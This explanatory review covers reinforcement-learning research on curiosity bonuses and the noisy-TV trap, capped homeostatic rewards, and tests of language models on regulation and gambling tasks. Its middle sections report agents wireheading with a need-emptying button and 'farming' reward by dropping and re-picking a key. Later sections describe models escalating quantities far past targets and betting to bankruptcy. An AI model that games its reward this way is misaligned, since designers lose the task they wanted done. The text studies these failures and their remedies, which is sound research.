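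Burda and colleagues had not noticed random signals distracting agents in their video games, so they tested for the problem directly. They put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. They tested two versions of the curiosity bonus, which summarised the observations differently. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

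The evidence consists of learning curves for the task reward, which don't show how long the agents spent changing channels. The television also combined randomness with control, since the agent could produce a new surprise at any time. A television with the same button but a fixed sequence of channels would have separated the effects of randomness and control.

A similar trap appeared in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge, which has very sparse rewards. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a version that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent with a curiosity bonus based on prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could never predict whether one more step would take it across. It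 scored 400 points on average, while an agent without the bonus scored 2,497.

### Predicting something that isn't random

One early remedy was to predict only the features of an observation that help identify the agent's action. This method ignores static on a wall, because the agent doesn't influence it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the method fails when the agent has a remote control, because the noise then depends on what the agent does. One of the two bonuses in the maze experiment used this method.

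Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, changes the question the agent has to answer. It works in three steps:

1. The designer creates a "target" neural network with random weights and never trains it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A second network receives the same observation and learns to reproduce those numbers.
3. The agent's bonus is the second network's squared error.

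The agent no longer has to predict its next observation. For the coin-flip pixel, the target might output 0.3 when the pixel is 0 and 0.8 when it is 1. The second network receives the pixel as input, so it can learn both outputs and its error can fall to zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 400 for agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation.

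The method fails when noise keeps producing new observations. A screen of 200 coin-flip pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The second network may never become accurate on all of them, so the agent can keep getting curiosity rewards for watching the screen.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested the effect of a random signal in a four-room maze. In one room, an extra coordinate of the agent's observation jumped to a random value at every step. An agent with a novelty bonus (random network distillation) spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as a goal-pursuing agent without one. It continued to do so after it had found the goal, so the extra time was not just part of the search. Its success rate was 90% without the noise and fell by only about 11% with it.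 The two agents used quite different algorithms, so comparing the same agent with and without the bonus would give stronger evidence.

The bonus can also make agents repeat odd behavior when no television is present. Once the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus.

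### Paying for improvement

Capping the total bonus would limit the damage, but the noise would still attract the agent until it reached the cap. Other remedies try to reward only reducible uncertainty. One is to train several prediction networks and reward the agent where they disagree. On the coin-flip pixel they should all settle on 0.5, so the bonus disappears. Another is to estimate the size of the noise and subtract it. A third is to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the predictions. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that researchers have never agreed on a definition of learning progress, and the choice of measure matters.

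If improvement is measured in the obvious way, as the drop in error on an observation after the network trains on it, the agent is rewarded for visiting the coin-flip pixel. Suppose q is 0.5 and the pixel shows 1. The update moves q to 0.55, and the error on that outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent receives a reward of 0.0475, the same as on its first visit to the learnable pixel. This improvement doesn't help it predict the next flip, but it receives at least this much, on average, at every visit.

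Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, introduced, avoids this by measuring errors on new observations. Its reward is

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′)

where o is the current observation, a is the action and MSE(o′) is the current network's mean squared error in predicting the next observation, o′. A second network, g, estimates the average log error that the previous version of the prediction network would have made in that situation. For the coin-flip pixel, both versions have an error of 0.25, so the reward is zero. For the learnable pixel, an update that lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.2025 earns 0.21.

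The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement, so cutting an error from 0.0025 to 0.002025 also earns 0.21. Even when errors are negligible, the reward fades only once the network stops improving. Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the network has gained no information.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. An image of 0 always led to the same 0, while an image of 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. A method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to reach zero and temporarily gave a higher reward for the random digits.

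The second experiment compared random images the agent only sees with random images it can trigger. The agents explored a three-room maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. One version had a wall of random pixels, and another replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. With Learning Progress Monitoring, agents visited an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. The reported average across all versions implies about 1,269 without noise, so neither kind of noise reduced their exploration. Agents using the rival methods explored less with noise, especially when they could trigger it.

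In the third experiment, agents had to explore the possible positions and speeds of a car in a valley. An extra action froze the car and showed random numbers instead of its true state, so an agent that kept choosing it made no progress. Agents that predicted only action-related features covered 91% of the possibilities without this extra action and 13% with it. Random network distillation fell from 46% to 28%, disagreement between networks from 91% to 61%, and Learning Progress Monitoring from 77% to 67%. Learning Progress Monitoring therefore did best with the extra action, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because each method had five runs and results varied widely. Without the extra action, four of the six other methods did better.

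The same paper added random photographs to the "do nothing" actions in six Atari games, where agents also received the game's own rewards. Learning Progress Monitoring lost 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score. These experiments measured how the noise affected exploration and scores, but not how long agents kept pursuing it.

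### Time spent in the random half

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured that time directly. Their reward is

r = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

where e is the current prediction error for action a in state s. The second term, c, comes from a "critic" network that estimates how much error will remain once the prediction network has learned all it can. The coin-flip pixel then earns about 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while the learnable pixel can earn up to 0.25 at first and less as its error falls.

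If the critic sets this floor too low for a noisy place, the agent keeps returning and collects the data that correct the error. A floor set too high for a learnable place removes the bonus, so the agent may stay away and leave the error uncorrected, as in the hot stove effect. The critic also learns from errors measured just after each update, so some of the false improvement in the pixel example can remain.

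The test was a grid of 30 × 30 squares, each showing 200 black or white pixels. Every square in the left half always showed the same pattern, and every square in the right half showed a new random pattern on each visit. The agents started just inside the random half and took 35,000 steps. They all used the same prediction network and the same rule for choosing moves, apart from a comparison agent that moved at random. The table gives averages over five runs, with the prediction error measured on the learnable half:

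| What the agent was paid for | Time in the random half, late in training | Final prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 100% | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, using the pixels | 98.7% | 6.84 |
| Visiting rarely visited squares | 41.3% | 5.59 |
| Improvement on the same observation | 67.8% | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 57.4% | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, using the position | 47.2% | 2.22 |
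| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each square | 68.0% | 1.91 |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 29.1% | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 4.7% | 1.74 |

Rewarding agents for prediction error raised the share of time they spent in the random half from 57% to nearly all, and they learned almost nothing about the other half. Agents rewarded with random network distillation also got stuck in the random half when the method used pixels, but not when it used the agent's position, which repeats. Rewarding improvement in predicting the same observation did worse than random movement, as the pixel example would suggest.

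The time agents spent in the random half doesn't fully explain how much they learned. Agents rewarded for going to rarely visited squares spent less time there than agents that moved randomly, but their final error was more than twice as high. The simpler version of Curiosity-Critic spent 68% of its time in the random half but had the second-lowest error among methods that didn't know the noise level. How an agent divides its time among the learnable squares probably matters too.

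The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the size of the reward it produced. With 200 coin-flip pixels, the best prediction has a total squared error of 50, so the lowest error an agent can expect on any visit is the square root of 50, about 7.07. A designer could remove the noise and give a fixed reward of 7.07 for every visit to the right half. Agents would presumably stay there just as long, because a steady bonus that never runs out was enough in Prasad's grid.

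Elmoznino and colleagues ran games with and without noise, which gives the cleanest evidence that noise causes the failure. In Mastermind, the agent guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and learns how many it got right. Agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as agents trained directly on the task. In the noisy version, the game secretly replaced pegs of one colour with random colours before scoring each guess. Agents rewarded for surprise then did worse than random guessing, while two rewards for learning progress still worked well. The same reversal occurred in a game about discovering the rules of potions.

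In a third task, agents chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave noisier measurements than others. The agents' surprise reward was supposed to help them choose useful measurements, but as training went on, the reward rose while the measurements became less useful.

Agents can also create the unpredictability themselves. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) criticise methods for language models that compute a "curiosity" bonus from the model's own output. One such method rewards perplexity, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the words it wrote. A model might be able to raise this bonus just by writing less predictably.

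### Why a random task reward is different

These agents stayed with random signals because their designers had defined reward as unpredictability. An ordinary agent also computes prediction errors, but it uses them to correct its value estimates, not as reward. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) describes the standard aim as maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards, which has no term for the spread of those rewards.

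If one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2 or 0 with equal chance, an ordinary agent values both at about 1. Particular learning rules can bias these values, and in simple learners the bias often favours the steady lever.

The result changes if the designer pays the agent for the size of its prediction errors. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) defines such an exploration reward:

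exploration reward = |r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

For these levers, with no later rewards, the steady one eventually earns an exploration reward of 0, while the random one keeps earning about 1. If a designer added half of the exploration reward to the task reward, the random lever would be worth 1.5 to the agent. The agent would choose it over a guaranteed 1.4 and lose an average of 0.4 in task reward on every pull. The variance of the task reward would cause this compulsive pursuit, but only because the designer had rewarded the agent for that variance.

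The method in that paper uses separate value estimates for exploring and for doing the task, so the preference does not have to carry over to the final policy. Another safeguard is to keep the sign of the error. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that signed errors steer an agent away from disappointing states, while absolute errors reward disappointment as much as success. Once the estimate for the random lever has settled, its signed errors average zero.

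A source of random task rewards can also attract a curious agent because it looks unpredictable. In the nine-room maze, a slot machine that never paid out could still hold an agent rewarded for prediction error, because its spinning reels would be as unpredictable as the television. To test whether the payouts matter, an experimenter would have to hide the reels or remove the curiosity bonus.

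## Experiments with a capped reward that the agent can refill itself

A homeostatic reward is meant to run out, unlike a curiosity bonus, which can continue for as long as an agent watches a noisy screen. The agent has internal needs that grow over time, like hunger, and it gets reward only by relieving them. Once it has satisfied a need, it gets no more reward for relieving it until the need has regrown.

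### A reward for relieving needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Their "drive", D, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its target, and the reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's only need is food, and its drive is the square of its distance from the target. When it is four units short, its drive is 16. Eating two units lowers the drive to 4 and gives a reward of 12. The next two units give a reward of only 4, and two more overshoot the target and give a reward of −4.

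Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward, discounted over time, also minimises its discounted deviation from the target. The proof needs discounting because the undiscounted total reward depends only on the first and last states. An agent could then starve for most of its life and lose no reward, as long as it ate at the end.

The curved drive also makes random rewards less attractive. For the same hungry animal, a food source that always gives two units yields a reward of 12. A source that gives four units or none, with equal chance, supplies the same amount of food on average but yields a reward of 16 or 0, an average of 8. In a simulation with two such options, Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned to prefer the steady one. The hot stove effect also favours steady options, but it results from a shortage of data, while this preference is built into the reward.

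The same paper simulates overeating by adding a fixed bonus for tasty food, which the agent receives however full it is. In the example, the first unit beyond the target carries a penalty of 1, the second 3 and the third 5. A bonus of 4 per unit therefore makes it worthwhile to overshoot by two units and then stop. In the simulation, too, the agent's internal state settled above the target. Prasad's drug tile also gave a fixed bonus on every visit, but it had no penalty that grew with later visits.

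### The argument for bounded goals

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that AI systems should have goals for which too much is as bad as too little. With such goals, less is at stake and the agent has less incentive to take extreme actions, whereas an agent that maximises something without limit always has a reason to get more of it.

One objection is that a bounded target doesn't limit the effort an agent puts into reaching it. An agent whose goal is exactly 100 paperclips might go to great lengths to become slightly more certain of the count. A second problem is that the argument is about the behaviour that earns the most reward, which a learning agent may never find.

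Pihlakas's own tests illustrate the second problem. In a small grid, agents lost points whenever their food level was too low or too high. After about a million training steps, agents using DQN, PPO and a related algorithm scored between about −91 and −92, no better than an agent that moved at random. Handwritten rules scored 8. In a version where more food was always better, the DQN agents did as well as the rules, so they could find food but had not learned to keep their food level in the right range. The average scores don't show whether agents in the first version ate too much or too little.

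### Language models that should stop at a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a text version of the problem. At each step, the model read the current level of a quantity and its latest reward, then chose how much to add. The level also fluctuated randomly. Each model played every task 10 times, for 100 steps each time.

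With one quantity to regulate, both models mostly held the target. With two independent quantities, both often pushed one of them far past its target, usually after playing well for a while. In one game, the second quantity was already about 300 units above its target when GPT-4o mini added 15, 20 and 25 units on successive steps. The model kept raising the amount by five, with a few interruptions, until it added 325 units on step 99 and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. On the last step, it added nothing to that quantity and gave the other one the six units it needed to reach its target, so it could evidently still apply the rule.

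The reward shown to the model fell as the excess grew, so the escalation lowered the model's own return. The rewards in the game did not train the model to behave this way, because its weights were fixed. The random fluctuations alone do not seem enough to cause the escalation, since they were also present in the task with one quantity. A version without fluctuations would show whether they contributed.

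Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several untested explanations. The model may have copied the pattern of its own recent answers, fallen back on a learned habit of maximising, failed to keep track of two goals, or drifted into an unusual internal state during a long, repetitive task. The steady increase by fives fits the first explanation well, because language models can easily continue a sequence of numbers. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the current levels without its earlier answers.

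In another task, the models divided 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted away from an even split and gave all 10 units to one goal on every step from the 11th to the 100th. Telling the models to balance the goals improved their results considerably, but they still failed in some games.

The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it is hard to say how common they were. Both models are small ones from 2024, so it is also hard to say whether current models share the problem. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, points out that the failures start at different steps and affect either quantity, so average curves hide them.

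### Why the reward can't exceed 0.75

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a cap on the reward protects an agent during training. The main task was DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Finishing earns up to 1 point, and slower solutions earn less. In the second game, KeyCorridor, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

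The agents also received a homeostatic reward based on three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up an object reduces the need to grasp by up to 1, which is enough to empty it, and opening or closing a door does the same for the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squared needs:

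D(h) = h²(explore) + h²(grasp) + h²(open)

and the reward at step t is

D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1})

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If the needs didn't grow, picking up the key at the start would earn 0.25, and the first new view would earn 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. The agent loses a little reward when the needs grow.

Writing D₀ for the drive at the start and D_T for the drive at the end, the rewards in an episode add up to

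(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does.

With discounting, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

None of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the cap still holds. Under this formula, the agent does best by lowering its drive early and keeping it low. This reward resembles the "potential-shaped" rewards that would have prevented endless looping in the boat race. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes the link to reward shaping.

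### A button that empties every need

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, which means getting reward by acting on the reward signal instead of the task. In the ordinary game, the action does nothing.

Pressing this button at the start earns the full 0.75 at once. After that, a press only returns what the agent has lost through growing needs. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, then ten steps after a press each need is 0.0625 and the drive is about 0.012, which is the amount the agent has lost and would regain with another press.

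An agent that never finishes the task can therefore earn at most 0.75. For 200 layouts of each game, Metoyer calculated the discounted return from pressing the button once or twice and taking a shortest route to the goal. It was at least 1.46 on every layout, so the best policy uses the button and still completes the task.

The trained agents did not find that policy. Metoyer used PPO with 20 seeds per condition and two million steps per seed, and counted a seed as successful if it finished at least 90% of episodes near the end of training:

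| Game | Need growth per step | Advantage normalisation | Seeds that learned the task with the button | Seeds that learned it without the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

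Across the four DoorKey conditions, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 seeds with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. The homeostatic reward was useful when agents couldn't tamper with it. With normalisation on, agents learned DoorKey in only 11 of 20 seeds from the task reward alone, but in all 20 when they also received the homeostatic reward with slow growth. Adding the button to that last setup reduced the number to 1 of 20.

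### Why this doesn't look like craving

An agent fixated on the button should press it far more often than chance. With seven actions, an agent that acts at random presses it on 14% of steps. In DoorKey with normalisation on, the trained agents pressed it on 6% of steps when needs grew slowly and 27% when they grew quickly. With normalisation off, the figures were 10% and 19%. Only the agents with fast-growing needs exceeded chance, and they had more to gain from each press.

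Their other choices were also close to random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, with a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. The median agent had an entropy between 1.84 and 1.94 in every DoorKey condition with the button, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without it. Agents with the button got the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

Counting presses per episode would have been a misleading way to measure compulsion. A random agent that stays for all 640 steps presses about 91 times, so pressing more than five times per episode, as all 80 agents did, is not by itself evidence of compulsion.

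Metoyer proposes an explanation but did not test it. A nearly random agent with a button already collects most of the 0.75, so the homeostatic reward gives it little incentive to change anything but the timing of its presses. It also rarely reaches the goal, and frequent small rewards for relief may obscure the learning signal from those few successes.

A rough calculation supports the first step. An agent acting at random makes about six other moves before its first press. With γ = 0.99, that delay lowers the relief it collects by about 0.045. When needs grow slowly, their regrowth between later presses lowers it by about 0.01 more. A random agent should therefore collect about 0.70. After two million steps of training, Metoyer's agents collected about the same amount, 0.69 and 0.71 in the two slow-growth conditions.

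The training records also suggest that most agents never learned the task. Half of the 80 agents first reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, and only one never reached it. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. Pressing also did not keep increasing throughout training. With normalisation on and fast growth, it rose to 71% of steps early in training and then fell to 27%.

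Advantage normalisation may make the problem worse. An advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the agent's baseline, and normalisation rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to give every batch the same spread. If a batch contains many rewards for relief and perhaps one success, the relief largely determines the scale. Switching normalisation off didn't help agents with the button, but they might have failed anyway, because none of the 20 seeds without normalisation learned DoorKey from the task reward alone. The experiment therefore can't show how much normalisation contributed.

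### Charging for each press

The remedy that worked was to subtract a fixed cost from the agent's reward for each press. Metoyer tested it in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on:

| Cost per press | Seeds that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
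| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1 restored performance on the task in every seed, although the agents learned more slowly than agents without a button. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per episode on average, so they didn't have to give it up completely to do the task.

In a simplified version of the game, Metoyer calculated that the best policy does not press when the cost exceeds 0.0114. At a cost of 0.01, it presses once and then finishes. The threshold may be higher in the full game, because the simplified version leaves out the need to explore.

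The cost may also work by making random pressing worse than not pressing at all. With γ = 0.99, a random agent's discounted presses add up to about 14 immediate presses. At a cost of 0.01 each, they subtract 0.14 from the roughly 0.70 the agent collects in relief, but at 0.1 each they subtract 1.4, so the agent does better by avoiding the button. By this calculation, the break-even cost is about 0.05 per press. Metoyer tested no costs between 0.01 and 0.1, so a test at 0.03 might help distinguish the two explanations.

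To use this remedy, a designer must know which action changes the reward and penalize that action in a way the agent can't undo. Pressing Metoyer's button couldn't erase the penalty, because it was separate from the needs.

### Dropping the key to pick it up again

Because needs regrow, an agent without the button can also get relief by repeating an event. In DoorKey, for example, it can drop the key and pick it up again. Metoyer calls this "farming" and counts an agent as farming if it hasn't learned the task and repeats rewarded events more than five times per episode.

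With normalisation on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster. None of the 20 seeds farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, while 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. In replays at a rate of 1/20, the agents that farmed did so for whole 640-step episodes. They kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points of homeostatic reward per episode. Finishing would have earned them more on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked.

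Farming fits the definition of compulsive pursuit better than the button-pressing does. The agents repeated one rewarded act, failed the task and lowered their own return, although nothing about the reward was random. Failure to find the goal does not fully explain the farming. When Metoyer started agents in the goal room early in training, 10 of 20 still ended up farming, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

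Normalisation mattered more here. At a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of 20 seeds farmed with normalisation on, and none did with it off. But turning it off doesn't work in general, because agents can then fail to learn from a rare task reward. It also doesn't stop farming when the reward has no cap. With a fixed bonus for every event, all 20 seeds farmed even with normalisation off, picking up the key about 297 times per episode.

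In KeyCorridor, no agent was still farming the reward at the end of training. At the fastest growth rate, the median agent peaked at 28 key pick-ups per episode early in training, but later picked up the key only once or twice per episode and solved the task.

A safer design would stop the needs from regrowing. In DoorKey, agents whose needs didn't regrow learned about as fast as those whose needs grew slowly. In a separate test that rewarded each event only once per episode, all 20 seeds learned the task and none farmed the reward. Limiting the reward in this way removes the agent's reason to repeat an act, as Prasad's shrinking bonus for repeated checks does.

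Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which (39%) were not supported. Metoyer had expected that with a cost of 0.1 the agent would fail to learn the task in most seeds, and that farming would also appear in KeyCorridor.

### Adding randomness to the needs or the button

The needs in these experiments always grew at a fixed rate, and the button always worked. Making either random would not raise the cap, because the intermediate drives cancel however they came about, but it could change what the agents learn.

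Making the need regrow by random amounts would be a poor first test, because it changes the average reward as well as the spread. A need that always regrows by 0.1 creates a drive of 0.01, while one that regrows by 0 or 0.2 with equal chance creates an average drive of 0.02. Pressing the button would therefore relieve twice as much drive on average in the random case.

A better experiment would compare a button that always removes half the drive with one that removes all of it on a random half of presses. From the same starting drive, both would give the same average relief per press. Metoyer's agents never faced a button that had stopped working. To measure persistence, the experimenter could later disable both buttons and continue training, with equal exploration in the two groups.

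All the agents with the button used the same small network and, apart from normalisation, the same PPO settings. Metoyer considers the entropy coefficient the most important untested setting because the failed agents were so close to random. This coefficient sets how strongly PPO rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. A larger network or a different algorithm might learn the task despite the button. Either might also learn to exploit the button more efficiently, but the cap would still limit the homeostatic reward to 0.75 per episode.

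## Betting experiments with language models

In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests, GPT-4o mini sometimes kept adding to a quantity that was already far above its target. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave the same model and five others $100 of imaginary money and a slot machine, and counted how often they played until they had no money left. The models could stop at any time, and the games did not change their weights.

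The latest version of the study, for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, covers GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B from Google, Claude-3.5-Haiku from Anthropic, and LLaMA-3.1-8B from Meta. The weights of Gemma and LLaMA are public, so the researchers could examine the internal workings of those two models.

### Two games that lose money on average

Each bet on the slot machine had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake. The expected change per dollar is

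0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

so a $10 bet loses $1 on average. No pattern of betting can change that, and the best policy for expected money is to stop at once.

Every bet was $10 in half the conditions, and in the other half the model chose any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. The researchers tested each betting rule with 32 prompts, which covered every combination of five optional additions: an instruction to set a target balance, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 conditions, for a total of 3,200 games.

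The second game offered a choice of gambles. In each round, the model could take its money and leave or pick one of three bets:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payout per $1 | Average result per $1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 50% | $1.80 | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| Middle | 25% | $3.60 | −$0.10 | $1.56 |
| High variance | 10% | $9.00 | −$0.10 | $2.70 |

Gemma and LLaMA faced these odds. The most and least variable gambles also had the same average loss for the other models, so a preference between those two is a preference about variance. The maximum bet was $10, $30, $50 or $70, and the prompt included the goal instruction, the reward instruction, both or neither.

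### What the betting indices measure

All three betting indices start from r, the bet divided by the current balance. Betting aggression is the average of r over a game, with r capped at 1. Extreme betting is the share of rounds in which r is at least 0.5. Loss chasing looks only at losses that were followed by another betting decision, and averages

max(0, (r_next − r) / r)

over them, so it measures how much the bet grew as a share of the balance.

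A model can score on this last index without deciding to escalate. Suppose it bets $10 of its $100, loses, and bets $10 again. The first bet was 10% of the balance and the second is 11.1% of the remaining $90, so the index records a rise of 11%. For larger bets, the distortion is worse:

| Bet placed twice, starting from $100 | Share before the loss | Share after the loss | Recorded rise |
|---|---|---|---|
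| $10 | 10% | 11.1% | 11% |
| $20 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| $30 | 30% | 42.9% | 43% |
| $50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

After a single loss on the slot machine, the recorded rise averaged 58% when models chose their bets and 10% when the bet was fixed at $10. The artefact alone would produce a rise of about 10%. Some of the 58% must be artefact too, because the models that chose their bets staked a larger share of their balance, by an average of 19 percentage points. The published averages don't show how much of the 58% would remain without the artefact.

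The index also counts decreases in the share bet as zero, so random variation in bets inflates it. A model that chose between betting 10% and 20% of its balance by coin flip each round would double its share after a quarter of its losses and score 25%, even though losing had no effect on its choices.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the shrinking-balance problem and describe the index as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss. They also measured the change after a single win, which was 28% with chosen bets. A winning $10 bet takes the balance from $100 to $120, so the next bet must exceed $12 for the index to register an increase. Increases after a win therefore required bigger bets, though some could still be due to random variation.

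In one clear case of escalation, GPT-4.1-mini lost $10 in the first round of a game and then proposed betting its remaining $90, according to dpa-AFX's *Are Large Language Models Prone To Gambling Addictions?*, a news report on an earlier version of the study. The proposed bet raised the share of its balance at stake from 10% to 100%, an increase of 900%. Repeating the $10 bet would have raised that share by only about 11%, because the balance had shrunk, so in an average this one case counts as much as 81 repeated bets.

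A fourth measure, the moving-target rate, is the share of games in which a model raised its own target during play.

### Bankruptcy under fixed and chosen bets

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets. The table gives averages over 1,600 slot-machine games per model and betting rule:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Rounds, fixed $10 | Rounds, chosen bets | Average loss, fixed $10 | Average loss, chosen bets |
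|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $4.90 | $51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $9.96 | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $4.25 | $16.99 |

The bankruptcy rates exaggerate the difference because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the average fixed-bet game was shorter than that. Average losses are a fairer comparison, and they also rose for every model. They mostly follow from the total amount bet, since the expected loss is 10% of the amount bet. Claude, for example, bet $483 per game and lost $52.

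The models also went bankrupt in different ways. Claude and LLaMA typically played for a long time. Gemini played fewer rounds when it chose its bets, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came from a single large bet in the first round. Those bets were reckless, but they were not loss chasing, because Gemini had not yet lost anything.

### Bigger bets or more freedom?

Choosing the bet gave a model more freedom and also allowed it to bet more than $10. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet any amount up to it. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini played 50 games in each condition, with all five additions in the prompt. Each entry gives the bankruptcy rate with the fixed bet, then with chosen bets:

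| Maximum bet | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0%, 2% | 0%, 12% | 8%, 16% |
| $30 | 0%, 20% | 2%, 40% | 12%, 66% |
| $50 | 4%, 26% | 30%, 56% | 66%, 84% |
| $70 | 0%, 40% | 2%, 56% | 20%, 62% |

The models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets, even though they bet less per round. One reason is that the GPT models often declined to bet when the fixed stake was high. GPT-4o-mini, for example, placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 bet. Gemini allows a better comparison because it played all 50 games under both rules. With the fixed bet, it averaged $64.50 per bet (the last bet could be smaller) and 2.9 rounds per game. When it chose its bets, it averaged $47.90 per bet but played 5.9 rounds per game, and it went bankrupt three times as often.

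Playing longer means betting more in total, so the researchers also compared games at equal total stakes. By the time Gemini had bet a total of $200, 18% of its fixed-bet games and 34% of its chosen-bet games had ended in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy was more common with chosen bets in all 24 such comparisons, although 50 games per condition is too few to establish most of the individual differences.

A second experiment, on LLaMA, added one freedom at a time:

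| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Rounds | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Model picks a bet once, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Model picks a new bet every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
| Model picks a new bet every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

Almost all of the increase came from letting LLaMA revise its bet after each result. Letting it choose a bet only once made little difference, and neither did raising the maximum bet to $100.

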